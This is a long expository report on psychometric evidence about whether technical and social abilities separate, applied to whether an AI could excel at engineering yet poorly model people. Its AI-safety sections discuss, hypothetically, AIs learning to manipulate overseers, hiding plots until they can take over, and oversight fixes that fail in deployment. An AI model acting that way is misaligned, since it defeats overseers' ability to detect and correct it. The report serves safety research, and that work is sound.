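# General Ability and Separable Skills: What Human Evidence Says About a Machine Good at Engineering but Weak at Understanding People

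## The question and the measures used to answer it

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, usually also do well on others, such as arithmetic, remembering lists and finding the pattern in a row of shapes. Psychologists have measured this tendency for more than a century. Yet most readers will know someone who is good at repairing engines but regularly misjudges conversations, or someone with the opposite profile. The evidence on how separate skill with things is from skill with people comes from intelligence testing and from research on autism, brain damage and savant skills, which are skills far above a person's own general level.

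The question also has a practical form, which is whether a machine could design machinery or prove theorems at an expert level and still be poor at predicting and steering people. This matters to AI safety researchers because a system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide its activity from them or manipulate them, as *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues. A system that knows what people approve of can also produce a design that merely looks good, which makes human inspection weaker evidence that the design is good. These concerns have led to proposals to build capable systems without a human model, meaning the information inside an AI system that lets it predict people's thoughts, approval or behavior.

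In this report, technical ability means skill at reasoning about objects, mechanisms, space, quantity and abstract patterns. Social ability means skill at working out what people think, feel and will do, but does not by itself include influencing them. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. It requires some social ability and a motive to use it.

### What it means for two abilities to correlate

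Suppose a hundred people each take two tests. Express every score as a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and call the two results z₁ and z₂. Multiply them for each person, then average the products over all n people:

r = (1/n) Σ z₁z₂

This number is the correlation. Someone above average on both tests, or below average on both, adds a positive product to the total, while someone above average on one and below average on the other adds a negative product. The correlation ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation).

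If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first will average half a standard deviation above on the second. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about a third of the people who are above average on the first test are still below average on the second. With a correlation of 0.8, the share is about a fifth.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, used correlations to ask whether different mental abilities have anything in common. He tested the 24 oldest children of a Berkshire village school one at a time in his own house, asking them which of two tones was higher, which of two cards darker, which of two weights heavier. He compared the results with rankings of their cleverness by their teacher and of their "common sense" by the oldest child in the group. At a preparatory school that trained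 boys for Harrow, he compared pitch discrimination with the boys' places in school subjects and with a ranking of their musical talent. For the boys who took music lessons, the figures were these:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
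| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, though nothing obvious connects Latin grammar with telling two tones apart. Musical talent even correlated more closely with mathematics (0.51) than with the ear for pitch (0.40). Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* gives a modern example from the OECD's international school tests, where mathematics, reading, science and problem-solving scores correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

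Spearman knew about the exceptions. He remarked in a footnote that the best musician in that school was far from the top intellectually, and he pointed out that a correlation allows for such cases and even predicts how common they will be.

He also saw that imprecise measurement makes a correlation look smaller than it is. To demonstrate this, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. Neither shot perfectly, so the man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1, which is the true correlation because both aimed at the same bands. Psychologists still use this correction. It is important in studying social ability because a low raw correlation with technical ability could come from separate skills or from a poor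 test.

### From a table of correlations to g

Factor analysis is a family of methods for asking whether a few unseen dimensions could account for a large table of correlations. The simplest version has one such dimension, g, the general factor. It treats each test score as a sum of two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + something specific to test i

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, any two tests share only g, so the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings, λᵢ × λⱼ. This condition is demanding because six loadings have to reproduce fifteen different correlations in Spearman's table.

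All fifteen predicted correlations are within about 0.06 of the observed ones. The best-fitting loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. For example, mathematics and music should correlate at 0.75 × 0.65, or 0.49, and the observed correlation is 0.51. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between people on that test that g accounts for, which is about 92% for classics and 42% for music. Kyllonen puts the usual range for this share at 30% to 70% across the main models of ability.

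g summarizes a table of correlations between test scores. A person's g score is a weighted combination of their test scores, and IQ from a broad battery of tests closely approximates it. g therefore depends on which tests are included, and none of the six measures in Spearman's table tested whether a boy could work out what somebody else was thinking. Researchers disagree about what produces g, with explanations ranging from a single shared mechanism to many overlapping ones.

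Spearman held that any two different mental activities correlate only because both draw on one "common fundamental Function", or perhaps a group of functions. But Schneider, Mayer and Newman (2016), in *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*, recount how researchers kept finding tests, especially verbal ones, that correlated more strongly than their loadings on g allowed. By 1927, even Spearman accepted that g could not explain everything.

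### The hierarchy of abilities

If tests of imagining a rotated object, remembering a picture and recognizing an incomplete figure correlate more strongly than g predicts, they probably share something narrower than g and broader than any one test, in this case a spatial ability. For decades psychologists argued over whether g or these narrower abilities should be called intelligence. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) reports that both sides found support in the data, because the average correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 were too low for a single ability and too high for independent ones.

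The compromise was a hierarchy of abilities. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a three-level model based on his reanalysis of 460 datasets from almost a century of testing. Narrow abilities, such as mental paper folding, are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. The procedure amounts to doing factor analysis twice, first on the correlations among tests to get the broad abilities, and then on the correlations among the broad abilities to get g. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) found that the correlations among broad abilities are substantial, averaging between 0.52 and 0.66 depending on the method of estimation.

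Carroll's model resembled an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new reasoning problems without relying on learned knowledge) from crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and command of words). Test designers merged the two models under the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll. The merged model now has 16 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones, and most modern intelligence tests follow it. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, writes in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the joint name was a label of convenience that irritated both men, because Carroll put g at the top of his model and Horn did not believe in g. McGrew prefers to speak of a family of theories.

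Technical ability is easy to find in this scheme. It includes fluid reasoning, spatial ability and quantitative ability, which are all broad abilities with long records of testing.

Social ability has been harder to fit into the hierarchy. In a 1920 magazine article, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that social intelligence belonged alongside abstract and mechanical intelligence. But Schneider and colleagues describe decades of disappointing attempts to measure it, beginning with a test that researchers could hardly distinguish from a test of verbal ability. Carroll included it only as a narrow category called "knowledge of behavioral content". In its version of the hierarchy, *Intelligence across humans and machines* puts that category under specialized knowledge, with mechanical knowledge, geography and lip-reading.

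McGrew reports a more recent proposal to add emotional intelligence to the scheme as a broad ability. Mayer (2018), in *Intelligences about things and intelligences about people*, suggests sorting the broad abilities by their subject matter. Bryan and Mayer use this division to class spatial, quantitative and fluid reasoning as thing-centered, and emotional, social and personal intelligence (reasoning about personality) as people-centered. Verbal abilities are mixed because words concern both things and people. The thing-centered group corresponds closely to technical ability as defined above.

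### What the tests ask

A matrix-reasoning item shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. For example, the top row might contain circles, the middle row squares and the bottom row triangles, with the figures in each row having one, two and then three lines inside them. The test-taker has to choose the missing figure, a triangle with three lines, from several candidates. Harder items combine more rules or make them harder to spot. People can solve matrix items without having studied anything, so these items are a standard measure of fluid intelligence.

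Mechanical-reasoning tests use drawings of everyday physical situations. In one typical item, two men carry a load hung from a pole between them, closer to the man in front, and the test-taker must say who bears more of the weight. The answer is the man in front. A person can get this right by knowing the physics of levers, remembering what it was like to carry furniture, or imagining the strain on each shoulder. Experience therefore matters more in these tests than in matrices.

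The oldest standard test of social understanding is the false-belief story. It tests theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to other people and use these to predict their behavior. In the best-known version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves it to a box. The researcher then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has said where the marble is without allowing for what Sally believes. Most children pass at about four or five, so researchers give older children and adults harder stories, such as ones about what one character thinks another believes.

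Faux pas stories are harder and closer to ordinary life. In one, a woman has just moved into a new flat and bought curtains for it. A friend visits and says that the curtains are horrible and that she hopes new ones are on the way. The tester asks whether anyone said something they should not have said, who it was, why it was awkward, and why the speaker said it. To answer well, a person has to notice both that the friend did not know the woman had chosen the curtains and that the remark would hurt. The tester also asks a factual question about the story to check that a wrong answer does not come from forgetting what happened.

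The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test has no story. Each item shows a photograph of the area around a person's eyes, and the test-taker picks which of a few words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Bryan and Mayer found the test hard to classify because "irritated" is an emotion, but "comforting" and "playful" are closer to a trait or a way of behaving. They classified it as a test of emotional intelligence but conceded that it might belong elsewhere.

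Emotional intelligence is also the name of a personality trait that people report about themselves in questionnaires. Here it means only the ability measured by tests with scored answers. One item, which Kyllonen reproduces, describes a man named Hasad who has always managed to work out how appliances function but cannot get his new mobile phone to work. Test-takers decide whether he is most likely to feel distressed, confused, surprised, relieved or frustrated. In another test, which Völker (2020) gave to German students in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, test-takers judge what someone would feel before a presentation in a foreign language they have trouble with. They also watch short films of actors who express an emotion in an invented language, so that only face, voice and gesture can reveal it. Other items are about how to respond to a colleague who is upset.

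The two groups of tests differ in what makes an answer right. The rules of the grid determine the answer to a matrix item, and physics determines who carries the load. For many social items, the right answer depends on a theory of emotion, expert judgment, or what most people say. Critics have found several other weaknesses in the social items. Nearly all social items ask for a judgment about a person on a page or screen, with no interaction. Even those about handling an upset colleague only ask the test-taker to choose a response, so a high score shows little about whether they could persuade a real colleague to do anything.

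### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether technical and social ability are the same thing may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether the two correlate across people, whether they use the same machinery, or whether a person can learn one through the other.

The tests above can show whether abilities correlate across people, within the limits of the tests' quality, but they can't show why. People with long arms usually have long legs because much the same genes and nutrition govern the growth of both, yet arms and legs do different jobs. McGrew insists on a similar distinction between psychometric g, the factor that comes out of the statistics, and theoretical g, whatever in the brain might produce that factor. Nobody has identified theoretical g yet. Even Carroll, who believed in g, allowed that it might be a mathematical artifact.

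Whether two skills share machinery is a question about how each person's brain works. If the same brain systems do both jobs, damage to them should harm both skills. If not, an injury could take away one skill and leave the other. Test scores offer only a clue to which is true. Schneider and colleagues note that psychologists routinely assume that highly correlated tests involve overlapping mental functions and that barely correlated tests involve separate ones. They consider this a sensible starting point that can mislead in particular cases. One reason is that a correlation reflects only what varies among the people tested. Matrix puzzles and tests using photographs of eyes both require working eyesight, but in a group of people who all see well, eyesight contributes nothing to the correlation between them.

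People can use one ability to learn another even if the two are not highly correlated and no mental function is dedicated to the second. Schneider and colleagues mention computer skills, though for a different purpose. Programming is too recent for people to have evolved mental functions for it, so those who are good at it rely entirely on functions that evolved for other problems. Similarly, a person with little immediate feel for faces and tone of voice might still work out what others want through explicit reasoning or learned rules, which psychologists call compensation.

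This possibility is probably the most troublesome of the three for the machine. If general reasoning, given enough information about people, is sufficient to work out how they think, then a system that starts with strong technical ability and no social ability could use its technical ability to acquire social ability. By contrast, the correlation describes humans and may not hold for an engineering system, and an AI system does not have to divide its work the way a brain does.

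## Three views of what the human evidence implies for machines

Some AI researchers expect a machine with enough technical ability to acquire social ability as well, because they think both come from one general capacity to learn and plan. Others think designers could build a superb engineer that knows very little about people, and that such a machine would be safer than one that understands people well. Some psychologists and philosophers think human test scores have no bearing on machines. These camps overlap, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that the abilities come together, also came up with an early design for leaving social ability out.

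### The abilities come together

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has complained for years that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a chess grandmaster with no love life, or a professor who would be helpless outside a university. That makes it easy to imagine an AI as a very advanced nerd, dangerous only at chess. In an early essay, he replied that people who say success takes more than intelligence talk as if charisma came from the kidneys. It comes from the brain, he argued, so an AI that matched everything human brains do would also have charisma.

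*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the point but concedes that many of the most successful people are politicians, executives and pop stars, and that nerds don't run the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are concerned with the difference between humans and mice rather than the differences between people. On that scale, they argue, charisma and engineering skill are part of the same human endowment, even though individuals have them in different amounts.

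Both skills come from the brain, but that doesn't prove much by itself, because the brain also controls breathing, which nobody expects of an AI. Yudkowsky's better argument is that human abilities extend far beyond the problems that shaped them. The human brain evolved among people who had no metal tools, yet people later used it to eradicate smallpox, build aircraft and reach the moon, none of which evolution selected for. If an ability can extend that far, it would be surprising if it covered engineering but not understanding people.

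*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes the most extreme form of this view (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend). On this view, designers can't remove an AI's capacity to deceive and plot while keeping its capacity to engineer nanotechnology, any more than they could build one that drives red cars but not blue ones. The comparison assumes that the two capacities are inseparable, which is what it ought to prove. Someone who can drive a red car needs no further knowledge to drive a blue one, but an engineer who has never come across a human being would still have to learn that people feel hurt when a friend insults their curtains.

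Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave a more careful argument in a 2021 online comment. Suppose designers build an AI with a separate part for manipulating humans, then switch that part off or make it return wrong answers. The AI will still need another part that can learn skills nobody could have built in, such as repairing a teleportation device that hasn't been invented yet. Byrnes calls this part the "core of generality". He sees no way to prevent it from learning about people as well, so he expects the AI to rebuild the missing ability from scratch.

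The AI would also have a reason to learn to manipulate people. Byrnes doesn't think it would start out with any special interest in doing this, but it will have some goal, such as earning money, and skill at manipulating people helps with almost any goal. An AI that can choose what to practice will therefore tend to practice manipulation. For Byrnes, whether an AI can manipulate people depends partly on whether it has a motive to, because motivated learners acquire abilities.

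Byrnes uses the human evidence as an analogy. He thinks some autistic people teach themselves to model other people, and even to manipulate them, the same way they would learn to fix a car engine. Most other people rely partly on social instincts for this. He also thinks some autistic people find manipulation so unpleasant that they hardly ever do it, even when it would get them something they want. He says all of this is controversial and his own opinion. Whether reasoning can replace social intuition in people is an empirical question, but if Byrnes is right, a general learner that lacks an instinct can still learn the skill, only more slowly.

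The analogy leaves out how much chance an autistic person has to learn about other people. They grow up among people, share a language with them, and can often find out within seconds that a remark has gone wrong. A machine without any of that would have far less to learn from. Byrnes considers withholding information about humans, so that the AI doesn't know they exist or are worth manipulating. He doubts that developers could prevent leaks, and he doesn't know what useful work such a system could do.

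Byrnes would rather work on the AI's motives. Developers would build a detector that responds whenever the AI manipulates someone, thinks about doing so, or thinks about thinking about it. The detector would make the thought aversive, so the AI would drop it and turn to something else. He believes something similar happens in autistic people who dislike manipulation. He thought developers could build a detector that mostly works, but that one that always works might be impossible.

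The two abilities might also arrive at different times. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that evolution has done very little to optimize human brains for science, whereas people's ancestors competed with one another for power over a very long period. Einstein's level in physics would then be a fairly low bar, and the equivalent level in taking over the world would be a much higher one. If so, AI could for a time be far ahead of people in science but still behind them in politics. The usual reply is that science and taking over the world draw on much the same problem-solving, so the two abilities would not arrive separately. Ngo's argument also gives no reason to think that the gap would last.

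### Social ability can be left out

Byrnes's general learner needs information about people and a reason to use it. Several researchers have proposed taking away the information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "genie" for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The entry *Behaviorist genie* on Arbital, an online reference work that hosted many of Yudkowsky's ideas, describes a genie whose designers have kept it from modeling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. Such an AI might still be extremely good with material objects and technology, so it could accomplish something big enough to change humanity's prospects while having much less scope to manipulate its programmers. Yudkowsky knew of few other restrictions that would make an AI safer without making it useless.

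Building a machine that is good at engineering but weak at understanding people would be hard. One approach is for the AI to notice when its model of a situation is turning into a model of a mind, and to switch to an approved model. This requires a reliable way to recognize every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model the many things on the Earth's surface that humans have partly affected. A forecast of steel prices, for example, is partly a forecast of what steel buyers will do.

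The other approach is to avoid self-improving AI, use only algorithms that the designers understand, and have people approve each new subject that the system studies. Arbital concedes that these people would have a hard time if the system tried to start on a new area of human modeling every second. Even if the approach worked, the designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of AI safety, and the system couldn't help much in working out what people value.

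A comment below the entry is more skeptical. The commenter would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and finds it hard to imagine an AI that stays more or less under control until it starts thinking about people, because such a system would already have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely only on an AI's ignorance of people, but a weaker reason to reject that ignorance as an additional precaution, since precautions are meant for systems that have something wrong with them.

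*Thoughts on Human Models* argues for leaving models of people out of powerful systems as a precaution. Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the first such systems may well contain mistakes, and they ask which mistakes would do the least harm. Suppose a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its designers intended. A machine meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy a detailed model of human preferences might work toward whatever people most dread.

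Kumar and Garrabrant compare their other worry, about designs that merely look good, to teaching to the test. A student who passes an exam after studying the subject has probably learned it, but one who practiced on old exams may only have learned to pass exams. Leaving out the human model doesn't completely remove the problem. If an AI is designing a city's transit system, makers who keep rejecting versions with visible flaws may gradually select one whose flaws they can't see, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker.

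They acknowledge that a transit system is for people, so it's hard to specify the task without saying anything about them. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. And if somebody built an AI that could prove theorems or assemble objects atom by atom but had no idea what people want, it isn't obvious how to use it to make the future better.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this kind of system STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those subjects. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to make sure its reasoning stayed within them. Hubinger expects such a model to be much worse at tricking people than one with detailed knowledge of human behavior. It could still be very valuable,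 because problems like protein folding are purely technical and their solutions might help cure major illnesses.

Hubinger also finds serious weaknesses in STEM AI. A model that thinks only about its technical problems could still create other models that think about the rest of the world. And because the proposal's safety depends on the model not thinking about people, the model can't help with research on how to align AI with them, unlike every other proposal in his comparison. STEM AI might therefore give people powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

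### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, defended the idea in February 2021 against Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often taken to mean AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

Garrabrant argued that it may be possible to build a very capable AI for physics that doesn't model humans, that this may be safer, and that it may be enough to save the world. He thought it unlikely that all three were true, but likely enough to deserve a lot more work than it was getting. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim, but they disagreed mainly about whether more conventional approaches had a good chance of reducing the danger. Shah thought they did and Garrabrant didn't, so long shots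 were more attractive to Garrabrant.

Garrabrant also clarified an older claim from *Thoughts on Human Models*, which describes modeling people as very close to manipulating them. By 2021, he worried most that overseers who looked inside a system would be unable to tell the two apart. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to tell whether a machine was thinking about physics or about humans, but he had no hope that they could tell whether a machine thinking about humans was doing so honestly. On this account, a machine that never thinks about people is safer mainly because overseers can treat any thought about people as a warning sign.

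Shah objects that oversight itself teaches a machine about people. Human overseers can correct a system's reasoning as well as grade its answers, and Shah thinks this could make the system much safer. But a system that learns from such corrections also learns about the people who make them. Shah guessed that in physics, feedback on reasoning might increase the system's information about humans tenfold, though he admitted he had made up the number. In marketing, it might add only 1%, because the job is already about people.

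Giving up that feedback is also dangerous, because the system would have to discover how to reason by trial and error, somewhat as evolution did, and the result might be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk. He was unsure which of the two risks was worse and thought people should try to reduce both.

Shah's strongest objection concerned what happens as the machine gets smarter. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman STEM AI would be fairly safe, because turning on people successfully requires a model of them. He was much more worried about a vastly superhuman one. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. This is essentially Byrnes's argument. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on such a machine forever. He agreed that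 it only postpones the problem, and Shah said he was fine with postponing it.

So Shah and Garrabrant nearly agreed about the distant future. They also agreed that it would be good to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though Shah thought this had little to do with technical safety research. When a reader asked why companies would accept such limits if other methods were faster and cheaper, Shah said he and Garrabrant knew about those incentives and had left them out of the debate.

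Another reader suggested a compromise in which the machine could model people only as well as a five-year-old does, with no limit on its skill with physical things. But most five-year-olds can pass the test about Sally and her marble, so a machine at that level would already understand that people can hold false beliefs, and deception starts with that understanding.

### Yudkowsky's machine that plots in the open

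Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He described how an AI might turn against its operators. At first it works out that it could achieve more by taking over but doesn't hide this, because it hasn't considered how people will react to what they see. Later it models their reactions and behaves well until it can win.

Yudkowsky thought developers might delay that later stage by never giving the AI tasks that involved predicting how agents model one another. Combined with other methods he didn't specify, this might produce a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at modeling how others react to its actions. He considered such a machine conceivable but did not think it would save anyone. He said it would, by default, be an AI that "visibly overtly plots to kill you".

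Visible plots are better than hidden ones if the operators respond sensibly, but Yudkowsky expects them to train the plotting away. He predicts that a fix that works on simple problems will fail on harder ones, where the plotting will reappear. The operators will keep trying until they find a fix that passes every test they can safely run. It will then fail in real use, and that failure will kill them. The machine's weak social ability would have given them a warning, but its goals would be as dangerous as before.

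Yudkowsky doesn't fully belong to either camp. He expects general intelligence to extend to understanding people as well as things, and he said that avoiding certain training tasks is no "infallible ward" against that. But he also thinks engineers might deliberately create a gap between the two abilities, as part of a larger plan with many other problems to solve. A related hope is that AI systems will transfer what they learn between subjects less readily than humans do. Yudkowsky pointed out that such systems would also be worse at transferring good behavior from situations where people can check it to situations where they can't.

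His advice about training was specific. The most obvious way to teach a machine how people model one another is to have it predict huge amounts of human writing, since much of it is by or about people trying to guess what others think. *Thoughts on Human Models* similarly predicts that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would have fewer human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of today's leading language models have done the opposite, training them on enormous quantities of human text.

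*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) makes a milder case that technical skill need not bring social dominance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that his definition confused intelligence with power. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. Power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Developers now improve AI largely by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel doesn't think is strongly related to power.

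The example of the physicists is weak evidence here because it compares humans with each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that nerds don't run the world. Trump's power also comes with his office, as Patel says, so it shows little about his social ability. The point about training is stronger because it doesn't depend on human comparisons. Patel grants, however, that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. A commenter goes further, arguing that although people specialize, an AI with the right training data could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies of it could work together.

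### Human scores say nothing about machines

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defends IQ tests and g as measures of how people differ, but he thinks g is "completely irrelevant" to AI. He explained this view in two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published them on his blog.

The first view is Pinker's, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how a car moves. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to build better and better gadgets for particular jobs, and asks who cares whether the best driver of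 an autonomous vehicle would also be a good babysitter.

Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson argued that most people would surely call that AI superintelligent.

Pinker answered that in many areas, "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein held that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. Pinker considers this neither far-sighted nor practical. A faster Einstein would give the same advice sooner. Pinker has a fair point that genius in physics doesn't guarantee good judgment about how nations behave, and this is about as close as the exchange comes to the question of technical and social ability. But Aaronson had also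 proposed running Jane Austen's mind a thousand times faster and letting all these minds work together. Engineers who could copy Einstein's mind could presumably copy Austen's too.

In Aaronson's summary, the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker accepts g as statistically valid, and that g also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. Perhaps, then, g measures something abstract that would still make sense well beyond the highest human level.

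Pinker's reply, published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, compares g to the overall score in a consumer magazine's car ratings. Cars with more powerful engines may well also have better suspension and sound systems, but this doesn't explain how engines work. Similarly, it wouldn't be surprising if the better swimmers in a pentathlon were, on average, also the better fencers and shooters, but that wouldn't explain how bodies work or help anyone design a "superathlete". Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already remember strings of digits far better than any person.

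The analogies are good within limits. A submarine can travel through water faster than any pentathlete can swim, but it can't fence. Whatever makes performance in the two events correlate among athletes doesn't apply to a machine built for one of them. If the same is true of minds, the correlation between technical and social test scores in humans, whether strong or weak, wouldn't be evidence about whether a machine could be good at engineering but hopeless at understanding people.

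However, submarines don't learn, and Byrnes's argument needs only a machine that can acquire new skills and benefit from them. He never mentions g. Aaronson also answers the idea of one gadget per job. A 19th-century skeptic could have asked why anyone would want a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations, but a general-purpose computer can do all of these. By Pinker's own standard, whether abilities come in a bundle depends on the mechanism behind them, and some mechanisms are very general. Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off. People now use language models for all of these tasks, often the same model.

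Aaronson also doubts that human limits are much of a guide to what is possible. The size of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all restricted the brain's growth, and evolution never optimized it for number theory. He and Pinker differ over how far machines could go. But Pinker and people who worry about superintelligence disagree less about g than one might expect. *General Intelligence*, an online article that shares its title with Spearman's paper, dismisses g as the wrong topic for discussions of AI. It treats whatever separates humans from chimpanzees as the factor that matters there, and differences among humans as irrelevant.

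In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) extend the skepticism beyond g, rejecting the idea of a single scale on which AI climbs from narrow tools to human level and then past it. Building such a scale would require listing every kind of task, deciding how much each one counts, and combining the scores. Different but equally reasonable weights could produce a very different ranking. They argue that, at best, skill at IQ tests goes along with one type of cognitive capacity in one species.

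They expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, combining superhuman performance in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and brilliant insights with mistakes few humans would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which surpasses people in restricted areas and falls far below them elsewhere. A machine superb at engineering and poor at understanding people would fit this description well.

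It would be hard to confirm that somebody had built a machine that is good at engineering but weak at understanding people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assumptions about others, so a machine's engineering would reveal little about its social ability. They also warn that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine that misreads an easy story about a faux pas might still predict its overseers very well in another setting. Their model allows for a large gap between the two abilities but gives no reason to expect one, or to expect it to last once the machine has something to gain from closing it.

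### Where the views part

Pinker's objection has to come first because, if he is right about what a correlation can show, most of the human figures are irrelevant to machines. The next question is how large the correlation between technical and social ability is. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nerds and pop stars have different talents, but the test scores may or may not support that claim.

People use autism to support two different claims, which they often confuse. Many treat it as proof that someone can be strong with things and weak with people, which is a claim about how common that profile is. Byrnes uses it to argue that general reasoning can replace social intuition. If it can't, his case against leaving social ability out would lose much of its support from human evidence.

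Schneider's "savant" AI is named after human savants, but their skills, such as multiplying large numbers or drawing a city from memory, may have little in common with engineering. Evidence from brain damage tests the comparison with red and blue cars more directly. If an injury can take away one ability and leave the other intact, the two are separable in at least one kind of brain.

Garrabrant considers modeling people very close to manipulating them, while Patel traces power to authority and trust, so it also matters how much understanding people helps anyone influence them. For evidence about machines instead of humans, researchers can now give language models technical and social tests and see whether the scores rise together.

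## What a correlation between abilities can and cannot show

As Pinker's pentathlon example suggests, a correlation doesn't show what caused it. Psychologists have at least four explanations for why abilities correlate positively (the "positive manifold"): one common cause, overlapping sets of many small processes, abilities that help each other grow, and a few attention processes that most tests require. These explanations can fit the same scores, but they have different implications for what would happen to technical ability if social ability were removed.

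### The same correlation from two different minds

Suppose a technical test draws on 60 mental processes and a social test draws on 40, and that 15 of these processes serve both tests. The processes are independent of one another, each varies equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the processes behind it. Only the 15 shared processes make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is

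r = 15/√(60 × 40) ≈ 0.31

Deleting the 25 processes that only the social test uses lowers social performance, because only 15 of its 40 processes remain. Technical performance does not change.

Spearman's model can produce almost the same correlation. If the technical test loads 0.75 on g and the social test loads 0.40, their correlation should be 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Few studies could distinguish 0.30 from 0.31, and slightly different loadings would make the two figures equal. But in Spearman's model, removing g lowers both scores.

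This comparison is a little unfair to Spearman, because a loading of 0.40 means that g accounts for only 16% of the differences between people on the social test. Much of the rest could be specific to social tasks, and losing that part wouldn't harm technical ability. But deleting the 15 shared processes in the first model would harm both abilities. The effect on technical ability depends on which part is removed, and the correlation doesn't show what the parts are or whether anyone could remove them separately.

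### A common cause

Spearman came to describe g as a kind of mental energy. Later proposals for the cause of g include processing speed, brain size and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role in intelligence but report no general agreement that any one of them is the single cause of g.

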